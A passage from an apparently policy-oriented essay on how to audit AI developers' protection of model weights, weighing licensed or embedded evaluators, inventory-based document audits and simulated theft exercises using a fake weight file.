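Other proposals rely on private evaluators under public control. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that audit developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Evaluators who work there every day could keep up with weekly changes better than an annual audit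 team. They would also increase the number of people with access, and an intelligence service might try to recruit them.

Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. An evaluator who finds a forgotten copy of the weights needs someone who can order its deletion, just as NERC's auditors rely on enforcement staff.

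### Whether to start with document audits

Starting with documents makes sense partly for practical reasons. Illinois auditors will need to begin work in 2028 whether or not a standard exists, and they can examine inventories and access lists without putting a live system at risk. If most developers are near SL3, some of their remaining weaknesses are probably ordinary, such as old accounts, unneeded permissions and copies that nobody deleted. An audit that checks all 170 rows would find many of them. Hired attackers would also waste less time if the developer already knew where its weights were.

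One argument against auditing AI companies this way is that a clean report might reassure a board or a government that the weights are safe from a foreign state, when the auditors had only confirmed that the company followed its own procedures. Preparing evidence would also take up security engineers' time, as it does at utilities. An audit of last year's access lists will not prompt a company to start building a more secure data centre. The SL5 standard began with projects of that kind because they take years.

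A simulated attack answers part of this objection, since it can show whether a real route to the weights exists. It is a poor substitute for the inventory, because testers who got in through a contractor's account would have no reason to look for the backup of W-31. It would be better to do a short version of both in the first year. Auditors would check every item in the small populations and plant dummy violations, while a separate team tried to move a fake weight file out of the protected systems. Using a fake file lets the team attempt the final step of a theft, whereas the equivalent test in a grid control centre, operating a real circuit breaker, would be too dangerous.

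The published report should then state which attackers the test team imitated, how long the team had, and whether anyone noticed it. If the team imitated criminals and failed, readers would have some evidence for SL3 and very little for SL5. If the team succeeded, the developer would learn how the weights could be stolen after losing only a fake file.
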